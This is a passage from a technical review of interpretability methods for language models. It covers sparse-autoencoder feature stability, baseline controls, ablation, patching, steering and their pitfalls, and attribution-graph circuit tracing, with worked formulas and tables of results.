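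Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a close match. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and their labels more often described fragments of words. To allow for the difference in frequency, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the stable features still damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more. But the damage was averaged over ordinary text. A feature for Dallas would be active on few tokens but could still be essential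 when a question mentions Dallas.

Rarity doesn't fully explain which features are stable either. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) predicted stability from measurements of a single run. Predictions based only on how often each feature was active scored 0.610, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on six measurements, including how closely other features crowded around each one, scored 0.869. Stability also depended heavily on the number of active features per token. About 64% of features were stable with 64 active, but almost none were with 256.

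Gerasimov and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for the instability. If many features lie in the same small region of activation space, different SAEs may divide up that region differently, just as two people can correctly describe positions on a flat map using different pairs of axes. In an artificial test with 20 features in one plane and 80 spread more widely, the 80 reappeared almost every time and the 20 only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the unstable features from different runs occupied much the same subspace, although their individual directions differed.

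This makes the instability less alarming, but it doesn't help a researcher who has named one of those directions "France". Stability still isn't a measure of truth. SAEs with an ordinary ReLU and sparsity penalty are more stable than TopK SAEs, but they reconstruct GPT-2's activations less well.

Stability is better than label scores at distinguishing a trained network from a random one. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, but label scores could still be high.

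### A minimum set of controls

The table gives a reasonable minimum for a study that relies on SAE features.

| Control | Keep the same | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised transformer, with and without trained embeddings | Text, SAE design, labelling and scoring | Scores beside those of the trained model, with a separate figure for features active on many tokens |
| Frozen encoder and frozen decoder | Model, text and length of training | Every score for every version, without picking the best version for each test |
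| At least three seeds | Model, text and settings | How many runs contain the feature, and the matching rule |
| Planted features, for a new SAE design | Dictionary size and sparsity | Share recovered, separately for common and rare features |

These controls are practical for many studies. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100 graphics processor to train each dictionary. They didn't test transcoders but noted that researchers can freeze them in the same way. Studies of individual neurons have no learned dictionary to freeze or retrain, so the randomised transformer is the only one of these controls they can use.

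Agreement between seeds needs its own baseline, because a large random dictionary will contain a direction somewhat similar to almost any other by chance. Among 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest match to a given direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.15. A match of 0.7 is far above that, but an average similarity of 0.2 would mean very little. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* found that reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between dictionaries was still within 1.5% of the random value. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, calculates the similarity between two random dictionaries as a baseline.

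Two features can also point in similar directions without having the same effect on the model. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore recommends reporting both how many matched pairs have a high cosine similarity and how many have the same effect when removed.

Scores on these tests vary from run to run. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests, and advises against using two of its measures. The other measures were noisier than researchers had assumed. A gap of 0.03 between a trained and a random dictionary means little until researchers have measured how much the scores vary across repeated runs.

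If a feature with a good label doesn't reappear in runs with other seeds, researchers can check whether its neighbours span the same subspace in every run. If they do, the researchers can make their claim about that subspace and intervene on all of it, instead of on one direction that depends on the seed.

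## Test whether the model uses the feature

A feature can have an accurate label, appear with every random seed and be absent from a randomised network, yet still have no influence on what the model does. Researchers have to intervene on the feature to find out whether the model uses it.

Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, found clear features that failed this test. They trained two-layer transformers on artificial languages, including one made of arithmetic expressions with the operator written first, as in "+ 3 5". To finish such an expression, a model must track how many more terms the expression needs. An SAE on the first layer had a feature that was active exactly when the expression needed one more term.

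Forcing this feature on should make the model stop after one more term. Menon and colleagues set it to its largest observed value, to zero, and to the negative of that value. In the four examples they show, the model still produced the number of terms it needed (4, 1, 2 and 8) at every setting. They also varied an adjective feature in a simple English grammar across its whole range, which had almost no effect on the mix of nouns, verbs and adjectives in the output.

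The first model must keep count somehow, because more than 99% of its expressions were valid. Other features, which the researchers did not change, may carry the same count, so the experiment shows only that this feature doesn't control the output by itself. Adding a term to the SAE's training that rewards causal effects often produced features that did change the output, but only in these small artificial languages.

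### Ablation, patching and steering

For an SAE feature, the three kinds of intervention are versions of one formula:

x′ = x + (α − z)d

Here x is the model's activation, z is the feature's current strength, d is its direction, and α is the strength that researchers want it to have. Everything else in x stays the same, including the part that the SAE failed to reconstruct. The interventions differ only in α:

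| Intervention | New strength α |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero |
| Mean ablation | The feature's average over many texts |
| Resample ablation | Its strength on an unrelated text |
| Patching | Its strength on a second prompt, chosen to differ in one respect |
| Steering | Any strength the researchers choose, often above the natural maximum |

Zero is a reasonable replacement for an SAE feature's activation because these features are inactive by default, as Mueller (2024) points out in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*. Neurons and attention heads have no such default, so setting one to zero may put the model in a state it never normally reaches.

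Patching gives researchers the most control because they choose the second prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation of the original prompt finds those that deal with the language. Neither patch will find parts that treat the original and second prompts alike, such as one that makes the model answer with a place.

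### Measuring the effect

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, measure the effect of changing an activation a as the resulting change in some output measure m:

effect = m(clean prompt, with a set to a_patch) − m(clean prompt)

For the prompts "The teacher" and "The teachers", m could be the log probability of "are" minus the log probability of "is", so it is negative when the model prefers "is".

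Measuring this exactly takes a separate run for every feature, and a model may have millions. Researchers therefore often estimate the effect from the gradient, the rate at which m changes as a changes:

effect ≈ (gradient of m at a_clean) × (a_patch − a_clean)

Two forward runs and one backward run give this estimate for all features at once. It assumes that the gradient stays the same all the way from the old value to the new one. Suppose a plural feature has strength 0 on "The teacher" and 2 on "The teachers", and that m depends on it like this:

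m = −4 + 2a + 0.5a²

Patching raises m from −4 to 2, a true effect of 6, and the model switches from "is" to "are". The gradient at a = 0 is 2, so the estimated effect is 2 × 2 = 4, which would raise m only to 0 and leave the model undecided. Averaging the gradient at several points between a = 0 and a = 2 gives about 3, so the estimate becomes about 6. Marks and colleagues used this slower method, called integrated gradients, because the simple estimate was too low in the earliest parts of their model. For the few features that matter most to a claim, researchers should run the real intervention.

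The choice of m also affects which features the analysis finds. Marks and colleagues found a feature in the small model Pythia-70M that helps to continue numbered lists. It seemed not to depend on any earlier features, because none had a large enough effect on the final answer. Mueller repeated the analysis with that feature's own activation as m. This revealed earlier features for individual numbers, then for sequences of numbers, then for increasing sequences.

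### Necessity and sufficiency

In these experiments, an activation is necessary if replacing it breaks the behaviour, and sufficient if restoring only that activation recovers the behaviour in a run that had lost it. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first test noising and the second denoising, and show that the two can give different results.

Suppose a model needs both a France feature and a "capital of" feature to answer "Paris". If researchers disable either one, the model no longer gives that answer, so both are necessary. But if they start from "The language of Italy is" and restore only one of the features, the model still won't answer "Paris", so neither is sufficient alone. An automated search that restores parts one at a time can miss one or both features in such a pair, according to *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025).

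If the dictionary has split the concept of France into two features, and either is enough to produce the answer, then restoring one brings the answer back but removing one changes nothing. Each feature is sufficient but not necessary, so a researcher who only ablated them one at a time would wrongly conclude that the model uses neither.

A positive result on one test can also mislead. Ablating a supposed France feature may break an answer because the feature actually keeps the text in English. Restoring the whole residual stream just before the last step brings back any answer, because the stream already contains the result of all the earlier computation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends checking that patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, and both effects hold on new examples.

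Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, apply the same two ideas to a whole dictionary. They used the task of finishing "John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary" and not "John", and took m to be the model's preference for the right name:

sufficiency = (average m using only the SAE's reconstructions) / (average m of the untouched model)

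To test necessity, they instead replaced each activation with its average plus the part that the SAE had failed to reconstruct. If the model can still do the task, the SAE has missed something the model uses for it. They also built a comparison dictionary directly from the names and their positions. With some SAEs trained on sentences from this task, they could edit those attributes about as well as with the comparison dictionary.

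### Verb agreement and a biased classifier

Marks and colleagues looked for the features that Pythia-70M uses to make verbs agree with their subjects. They trained SAEs on the model's attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream. They then took pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, estimated the effect of every feature, and kept the features whose estimated effect was above a threshold.

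Fewer than 100 features and SAE error terms accounted for most of the model's preference for the right verb, measured on new sentences and from the third layer onwards. Removing a few of them destroyed the preference. Neuron circuits needed about 1,500 units to account for half of the preference. But Arora and colleagues later found much smaller neuron circuits by using the MLP neurons' own activations.

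One circuit handles sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete" and not "managers". Some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others detect the end of the clause "that the managers like" and carry the subject's number there. To keep the circuit small enough to label by hand, the researchers raised the threshold for including parts until 86 remained. These accounted for only about a fifth of the model's preference for the matching verb, so the description is plausible but leaves out most of the behaviour.

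The second experiment is stronger evidence of use because it tested a prediction about how a classifier would change. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to distinguish professors' biographies from nurses'. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could use gender instead of profession. They then tested it on equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

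They found 67 features behind the classifier's decisions, read examples of each, and judged 55 to be irrelevant to the job, such as features that promote words associated with women. They set these 55 to zero:

| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
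| Removed, then retrained on the same biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The worst group is the one the classifier got wrong most often among male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses.

General damage to the model can't easily explain this result, because it would have pushed accuracy on both profession and gender towards 50%, whereas accuracy on profession rose by 27 percentage points. The researchers chose the features by inspecting them, without using any balanced data. When they instead removed the 55 neurons that contributed most to predicting gender on the balanced data, accuracy on profession reached only 75.5%.

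### Steering compared with simpler methods

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested SAE features on a much wider range of concepts. They took 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B, and compared ways of detecting each concept in text and of making the model write about it. A language model graded the steered answers from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

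score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If a method gets a zero on any of the three, its overall score is zero, so it can't do well by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" endlessly.

| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
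| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference in means is the average activation on texts that contain the concept minus the average on texts that don't. It takes far less work than training an SAE, and it did better on both tests.

The last two rows are the most relevant to whether a model uses a feature. Using labelled examples to choose SAE features made concept detection much better but steering slightly worse. So a feature that tracks a concept well may not be able to change the output.

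Some of the SAEs' poor performance came from bad labels, as *AxBench* acknowledges. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched features of Gemma-2-9B to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They kept the 50 best matches and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. On several forums, these features steered about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, but not as well as prompting. Selecting features for their effect on the output made only a modest difference.

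This is a large improvement, but it doesn't show that SAEs match LoRA on the same concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only concepts for which the SAE had a well-matched feature, while their LoRA score was measured on the original concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the concepts they kept than on the original ones, which suggests that the kept concepts were easier. When they tested 100 random features using the features' existing labels, the scores were close to the original SAE results.

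Even a perfect steering score would show only that a feature can push the output towards a concept, not that it does so when the model runs normally.

### Values the model never produces

Steering often sets features to strengths far beyond any the model produces itself. Holding the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, for example, is weak evidence of what the feature does at its usual strength.

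Patching can have the same problem, even though it uses only values from real runs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a circle. Suppose a model's activations on two units always stay within a distance of 1 from the centre. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both possible. Copying the first value of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), a point the model never produces because it is about 1.41 from the centre.

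Grant and colleagues tested three common methods of altering activations, including replacing them with an SAE's reconstructions. With each method, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other. This shift is harmless if, for instance, it's in a direction that doesn't affect the next layer's output. But unnatural activations can also turn on parts of the network that are normally inactive, and these may produce the answer the researchers expected.

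A dose-response curve helps to distinguish a feature the model normally uses from one that affects the output only at unnatural strengths. Researchers set the feature to a series of strengths, from zero through its natural range and beyond, and plot the effect. If the model normally uses the feature, the output should change somewhere within the natural range, either gradually or in a step. A curve that stays flat until three times the natural maximum is evidence that the feature can steer the model, but not that the model normally uses it. Researchers can also report how far the altered activations are from natural ones, using the distance between two sets of natural activations as a baseline.

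### When other parts compensate

Ablation can miss a feature that the model uses, because later parts of the network may make up for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that removing one attention layer can cause another to compensate. In the "John and Mary" circuit, backup heads start copying the name when researchers remove one of the heads that usually copy it.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for individual attention heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is what it adds straight to the score of the correct next token. If later parts do nothing to compensate, removing a head that adds 0.5 should lower the score by 0.5. If the score falls by only 0.2, the remaining 0.3 is self-repair:

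self-repair = (change in the score) − (change in the direct effect) = −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3

Some of this needs no backup component at all. Before scoring tokens, the model divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so the model divides by a smaller number, S′, and everything that remains gets larger:

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

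If the original score is 15 and S/S′ is 1.02, the change is 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair.

Self-repair varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded the original contribution, so researchers can't correct for it with a fixed factor. They can compare the ablation result with the direct effect, or hold later components at their original values during the ablation. If they suspect a backup, they can remove it together with the original part. These checks are especially important when an ablation seems to have no effect.

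### Damage that looks like a specific effect

Any large enough change will disrupt a model. If removing a France feature stops the model from answering "Paris", the feature may represent France, or the removal may have damaged the model's ability to answer anything. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage". In *AxBench*, stronger steering made the model worse at following instructions with every steering method.

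Researchers can test for damage by making an equally large change in a random direction, at the same layer and the same tokens. This control is fairly easy to pass because most random directions have little to do with what the model is computing. Eftekharizadeh's direction passed it, yet a direction fitted to scrambled labels had most of the same effect. A harder control for an SAE feature is another feature that is about as strong on the same prompt but has an unrelated label.

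The researchers should also run the same intervention on tasks it shouldn't affect. Removing the France feature shouldn't stop the model from naming the capital of Italy, choosing between "is" and "are", or predicting ordinary text about as well as before. If it does, a large effect on "Paris" isn't evidence that the feature is about France.

### Effects through an unused path

The hardest failure to spot is an intervention that has exactly the predicted effect by a route the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen in a network with three hidden units that simply copies its input x:

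hidden units: (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first unit + 2 × second unit + 1 × third unit = x

Only the third unit affects the output in normal use. The first varies with the input but isn't connected to the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

Suppose researchers run the network on input 1 and patch in activations from a run on input 5, but only along the direction that combines the first two hidden units equally. Of these two units, only the first differs between the runs, but the patch spreads that difference over both and leaves the third unit unchanged. The hidden units go from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so a signal from the first unit, which has no influence on the output, has switched on the second, which is normally off. The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which could mislead the researchers into thinking they had found where the network stores its input.

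Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small on the "John and Mary" task. They searched one MLP layer for a direction that would make the model behave as if the two names had swapped places. Patching along the best direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore, the reduction was only 13.5%. Patching the entire layer strengthened the preference by 8%. In the residual stream, they found a direction that reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it on average. After a similar removal, the reduction was still 127.5%.

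In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling this an illusion. They show that the genuine third unit in the three-unit network fails one of the tests. If researchers remove the part of its direction that the output weights ignore, patching along the rest gives 1.8 instead of 5. They also note that patching the MLP direction in GPT-2 changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a large shift in preference still matters, because several components often contribute to one answer.

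The reply is right that removing the ignored part can't settle the question by itself, but it doesn't explain why patching the whole layer failed to weaken the preference. If the layer normally carried the names' positions to later parts of the model, replacing all of its activations should have had at least some of the effect of replacing one direction. It might not if two signals in the layer normally cancel out, but Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely to happen in many layers. They also found an even more effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, so a patch can succeed even if the layer has learned nothing.

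The risk is greatest when researchers search for a direction by its effect on the output, as they did here. Training an SAE doesn't involve such a search, but picking the best-steering feature out of tens of thousands does to some extent. Researchers can patch the whole component as well as the chosen direction, and repeat the search with random weights in that component. If patching the direction changes the output but patching the whole component doesn't, they shouldn't claim that the model normally uses that direction.

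## Trace the circuit and measure what it leaves out

An intervention can show that a model uses a feature without showing what activated the feature or how its effect reaches the answer. For example, an 18-layer research model at Anthropic completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model probably hasn't memorised the acronym. Researchers might find one feature for the word "Digital" and another that promotes "DAG" without knowing whether the first helps activate the second.

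Ameisen and colleagues developed circuit tracing to answer questions like this. They draw an attribution graph, a diagram for one prompt that shows how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. They compute the graph from a modified copy of the model and then test it on the original.

### A copy that matches on one prompt

The first step is to replace every MLP layer with the features of a cross-layer transcoder. When the resulting replacement model runs by itself, errors build up because those in early layers change the inputs to later ones. Even with the largest dictionary for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's next token matched the original's on only 50% of the test prompts, which excluded easy cases.

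Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a closer copy of the model for each prompt, called the local replacement model. At every layer and token, they subtract the transcoder's reconstruction from the true MLP output and add the difference back as a fixed vector, called the error node. They also freeze two things at their values in the original run: the attention patterns, which set how much each head takes from each earlier token, and the numbers the model divides by to normalise the residual stream.

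On that prompt, the copy now has exactly the same activations and output as the original. This match doesn't measure the transcoder's quality. If the transcoder had learned nothing, the error nodes would supply the entire MLP output and the copy would still match. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) also points out that the match holds only for the given input, because the error terms are specific to it.

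### Why the edges add up

An attribution graph has four kinds of node: the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the possible output tokens. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is the source's activation multiplied by an effective weight:

edge(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

The weight measures how much of what the source writes arrives in the direction that the target responds to:

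w(s→t) = Σ_ℓ e_t · (P_ℓ d_s^ℓ)

Here d_s^ℓ is the vector the source adds at layer ℓ, and e_t is the target's encoder direction. P_ℓ adds up all the paths from layer ℓ to the target through the residual stream and the attention heads. The residual stream carries a signal forward unchanged. A head multiplies the signal by a fixed matrix and by the head's attention weight on the source's token.

Freezing matters because it keeps these weights constant. Suppose a head gives "Digital" half of its attention. With that share frozen, doubling the "Digital" feature's activation doubles the feature's contribution through that head. In the original model, the same change could also alter how much attention "Digital" gets, and the contribution would then no longer be proportional to the activation. Normalisation causes a similar problem, because the model divides each contribution by a number that depends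 on all the others. The MLP layers are nonlinear too, but the transcoder features replace them.

After freezing, the total input to a feature is simply the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose a feature has three inputs:

| Source | Activation × weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 2.0 × 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Feature B | 1.0 × −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Error node | | 0.5 |
| Total | | 1.4 |

If the feature's threshold is 1.0, it is active with strength 1.4. Without the error node, its input would be 0.9 and it would be inactive. Features A and B therefore don't explain why this feature is active, and researchers can't trace the remaining 0.5 further back because error nodes have no incoming edges.

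### Pruning, grouping and labelling

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To decide what to keep, Ameisen and colleagues estimate each node's influence on the output, including its influence through other nodes. They take the absolute size of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. In the example above, the three inputs become 0.6, 0.15 and 0.25. Multiplying these shares along a path gives the strength of the path, and a node's influence is the total strength of its paths to the output. If A is the matrix of shares, the sum over paths of every length is:

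B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

By default, they keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold, while reducing the behaviour explained by about 20%. They show how the threshold affects the graph for another invented acronym, in which the model completes "The International Advanced Security Group (IA" with "SG":

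| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness, defined below, is the share of the important nodes' input that the graph explains. Here pruned nodes count as unexplained.

Researchers then label the remaining features and group those that do the same job on this prompt into supernodes. In the "DAG" graph, three features respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the initial D matters here, so Ameisen and colleagues group them into one supernode. The resulting diagram has a path from each word to a supernode that promotes its initial, such as "say D_", and then through "say DA_" to "say DAG".

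Grouping features depends on judgment. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate it, but no method covered all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique to reduce the manual work. Grouping is hard to avoid because many features are narrower than their labels suggest. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. A feature that looked like "say 'during'" was therefore active in only some of the cases where the model produces that word.

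### How much of the computation is missing

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. One of them, completeness, is the share of each node's input that comes from features or prompt tokens, averaged with more weight on nodes that influence the output more. In the worked example, the node's inputs have a total absolute size of 1.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 2.0. The error node supplies 0.5 of that, so 75% of the node's input is explained.

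The replacement score is stricter than completeness. It measures how much of the influence on the output can be traced back to the prompt without passing through an error node. If every node in a three-step chain is 75% explained, completeness is 0.75, but the replacement score is 0.75³, or about 0.42.

For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the scores were:

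| Dictionary | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two dictionaries explain individual nodes about equally well, but per-layer transcoders tend to produce longer chains, which give errors more chances to enter.

When the text is unusual, error nodes can make up most of the circuit. Ameisen and colleagues traced a model's refusal of a request for password-stealing software, where the request used scrambled spelling and capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't find out what had activated the refusal features.

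A graph can have a high completeness score and still be uninformative, because the score counts a feature as explained input even if nobody understands the feature. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) estimated in the companion study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Their results therefore show that certain mechanisms exist in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but don't show how common those mechanisms are.

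The graph also shows only active features. Sometimes it matters that one feature kept another inactive, and researchers can see this only if they already suspect which feature was suppressed or compare the prompt with one that activates it.

A graph for one prompt also doesn't give the general circuit. In principle, researchers could read a general circuit from the weights between features that are the same for every prompt. But Ameisen and colleagues found that even many of the largest positive weights connected features that were never active together across about 150 million tokens. Such connections probably have no effect on what the model does.

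### Tests that can't fail

The graph describes the copy, so Ameisen and colleagues test its predictions by intervening on the original model. For the "DAG" prompt, they set each group of features to the opposite of its normal value. As the graph predicted, suppressing the features for a word weakened the group that promotes that word's initial, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "say DA_".

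These interventions are strong. A transcoder feature's activation is never negative in normal use, but the "say _A" group had to be set to −5 times its normal value before the output changed noticeably. The researchers also picked the range of layers that gave the largest effect for each group, so the results support the direction of the arrows more than their size.

Some of the predicted effects were also certain to appear. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, so researchers calculate the altered MLP outputs once, fix them at those values up to a chosen layer, and let the model run normally from there. Suppose the graph shows feature A activating feature B. If B reads from the residual stream before the chosen layer, only A's own output can change B's input, and it reaches B through the frozen attention. The edge from A to B was produced by the same calculation, so the experiment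 has to confirm it.

The real test is whether C and the answer change as predicted. Lindsey and colleagues give two reasons these later effects can differ from what the graph predicts. Mechanisms missing from the graph may overwhelm the effect, or the indirect path may not exist in the original model. They consider changes in the model's output the most important evidence. They also fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results.

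### Mechanistic faithfulness

A replacement model can produce the same output as the original model on a prompt but respond differently when researchers intervene on both. Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which the replacement model responds to interventions as the original does. Ameisen and colleagues measured it by making the same change in the original and the local replacement model, then comparing how the residual stream changed in each.

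One layer after the intervention, the changes in the original model and the copy had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. They agreed much less in later layers, especially in size. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is partly because the original model recalculates its normalisation after a change, while the copy keeps the old values. They froze attention in both models, so the test doesn't measure any differences that changes in attention would have caused.

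In another test, they ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how much each later feature changed. The graphs' influence scores ranked these effects fairly well, with a correlation of 0.72. But each ablation covered three layers, and direct effects within that range had to agree with the graphs, so 0.72 may overstate how well the graphs predict longer chains. Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better, but they were no more faithful on these tests and sometimes slightly less so.

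### Transcoders that take another route

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how a transcoder can come to imitate a layer by a different method. His example is a network that finds the absolute value of each number in a list:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A transcoder trained on random lists learned these two parts for each number. Olah then made 5% of the training examples the same list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned an extra feature that detected this list and produced the whole answer. The original network has no such shortcut, but the transcoder's training favours it because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature than for three. A researcher who found the feature could wrongly conclude that the network had memorised the list.

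Olah largely removed the false feature by also training the transcoder to match how the layer's output responds to small changes in its input. He presents this result as preliminary and doubts that a perfect match would be desirable in a real model with superposition.

Cross-layer transcoders can also hide steps. The researchers behind *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* built a two-layer network that calculates:

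(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The model's first layer works out the parts needed for each XOR, and the second combines them. A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly, but its eight working features were all in the first layer. They formed a lookup table that wrote the final answer directly. Per-layer transcoders, which can't write to later layers, kept the second step.

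The sparsity penalty also encourages this shortcut because it depends on the combined length of all the vectors a feature writes. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 and gains another of the same length for a later layer, the combined length rises only to √2 (about 1.41). Activating a separate feature in the later layer would add a full second penalty.

Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders produced conflicting graphs of how Gemma-2-2B continues the MIT software licence, in which "sell" follows "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The per-layer graph contained a general circuit for lists of present-tense verbs, along with features that promote forms of "sell". The cross-layer graph looked like pure memorisation, with early token features leading almost directly to the answer.

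The verb features seem to be real. They were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls, and suppressing them made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell". These results don't show which graph is right about the licence, because nobody knows the true circuit. The researchers accept that the cross-layer graph could be correct and that the extra steps in the per-layer graph could be artifacts. The paper's abstract calls the evidence from language models preliminary. Still, a missing intermediate step in a cross-layer graph is weak evidence that the model skips that step.

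Researchers can also trace a circuit that is already partly known. In 2023, Hanna and colleagues found neurons in GPT-2 Small that help it complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" by promoting years later than the first. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* found cross-layer features that also favoured later years, but the most influential one promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year. It could promote 62 even when the starting year was 1790. The neurons' effects had followed the starting year much more closely. Goodfire selected its features from a single prompt, so the difference may come partly from that selection and not from the transcoder.

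Tracing neurons, as Arora and colleagues did, avoids the errors that come from imitating the model's computation. But their method also freezes the model's nonlinear parts, so its results need to be tested with interventions too.

### Why attention goes where it does

Freezing attention lets researchers trace what a head carries from one token to another, but doesn't show why the head attended to the source token. Sometimes selecting that token is the whole computation, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph shows only that the name came from its earlier appearance. Similarly, when the model answers B to a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces its "B" to the letter B in the question, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer.

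Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover this choice. A head gives each earlier token a score by comparing a query from the current token with a key from the earlier one. If both residual streams are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σ_i Σ_j q_i k_j (u_i · W v_j) + bias and error terms

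Here q_i and k_j are the strengths of the features at the current and earlier tokens, u_i and v_j are their directions, and W is a matrix that belongs to the head. Each term shows how much one pair of features raised or lowered the score.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, features for names of aunts and uncles on the earlier "Sally" helped attract attention from the second "Aunt". When Kamath and colleagues removed these features from the keys of the relevant heads, the model predicted common names for aunts instead. In the multiple-choice question, "correct answer" features on the text of option B attracted attention. Suppressing them there and adding them to another option changed the model's answer.

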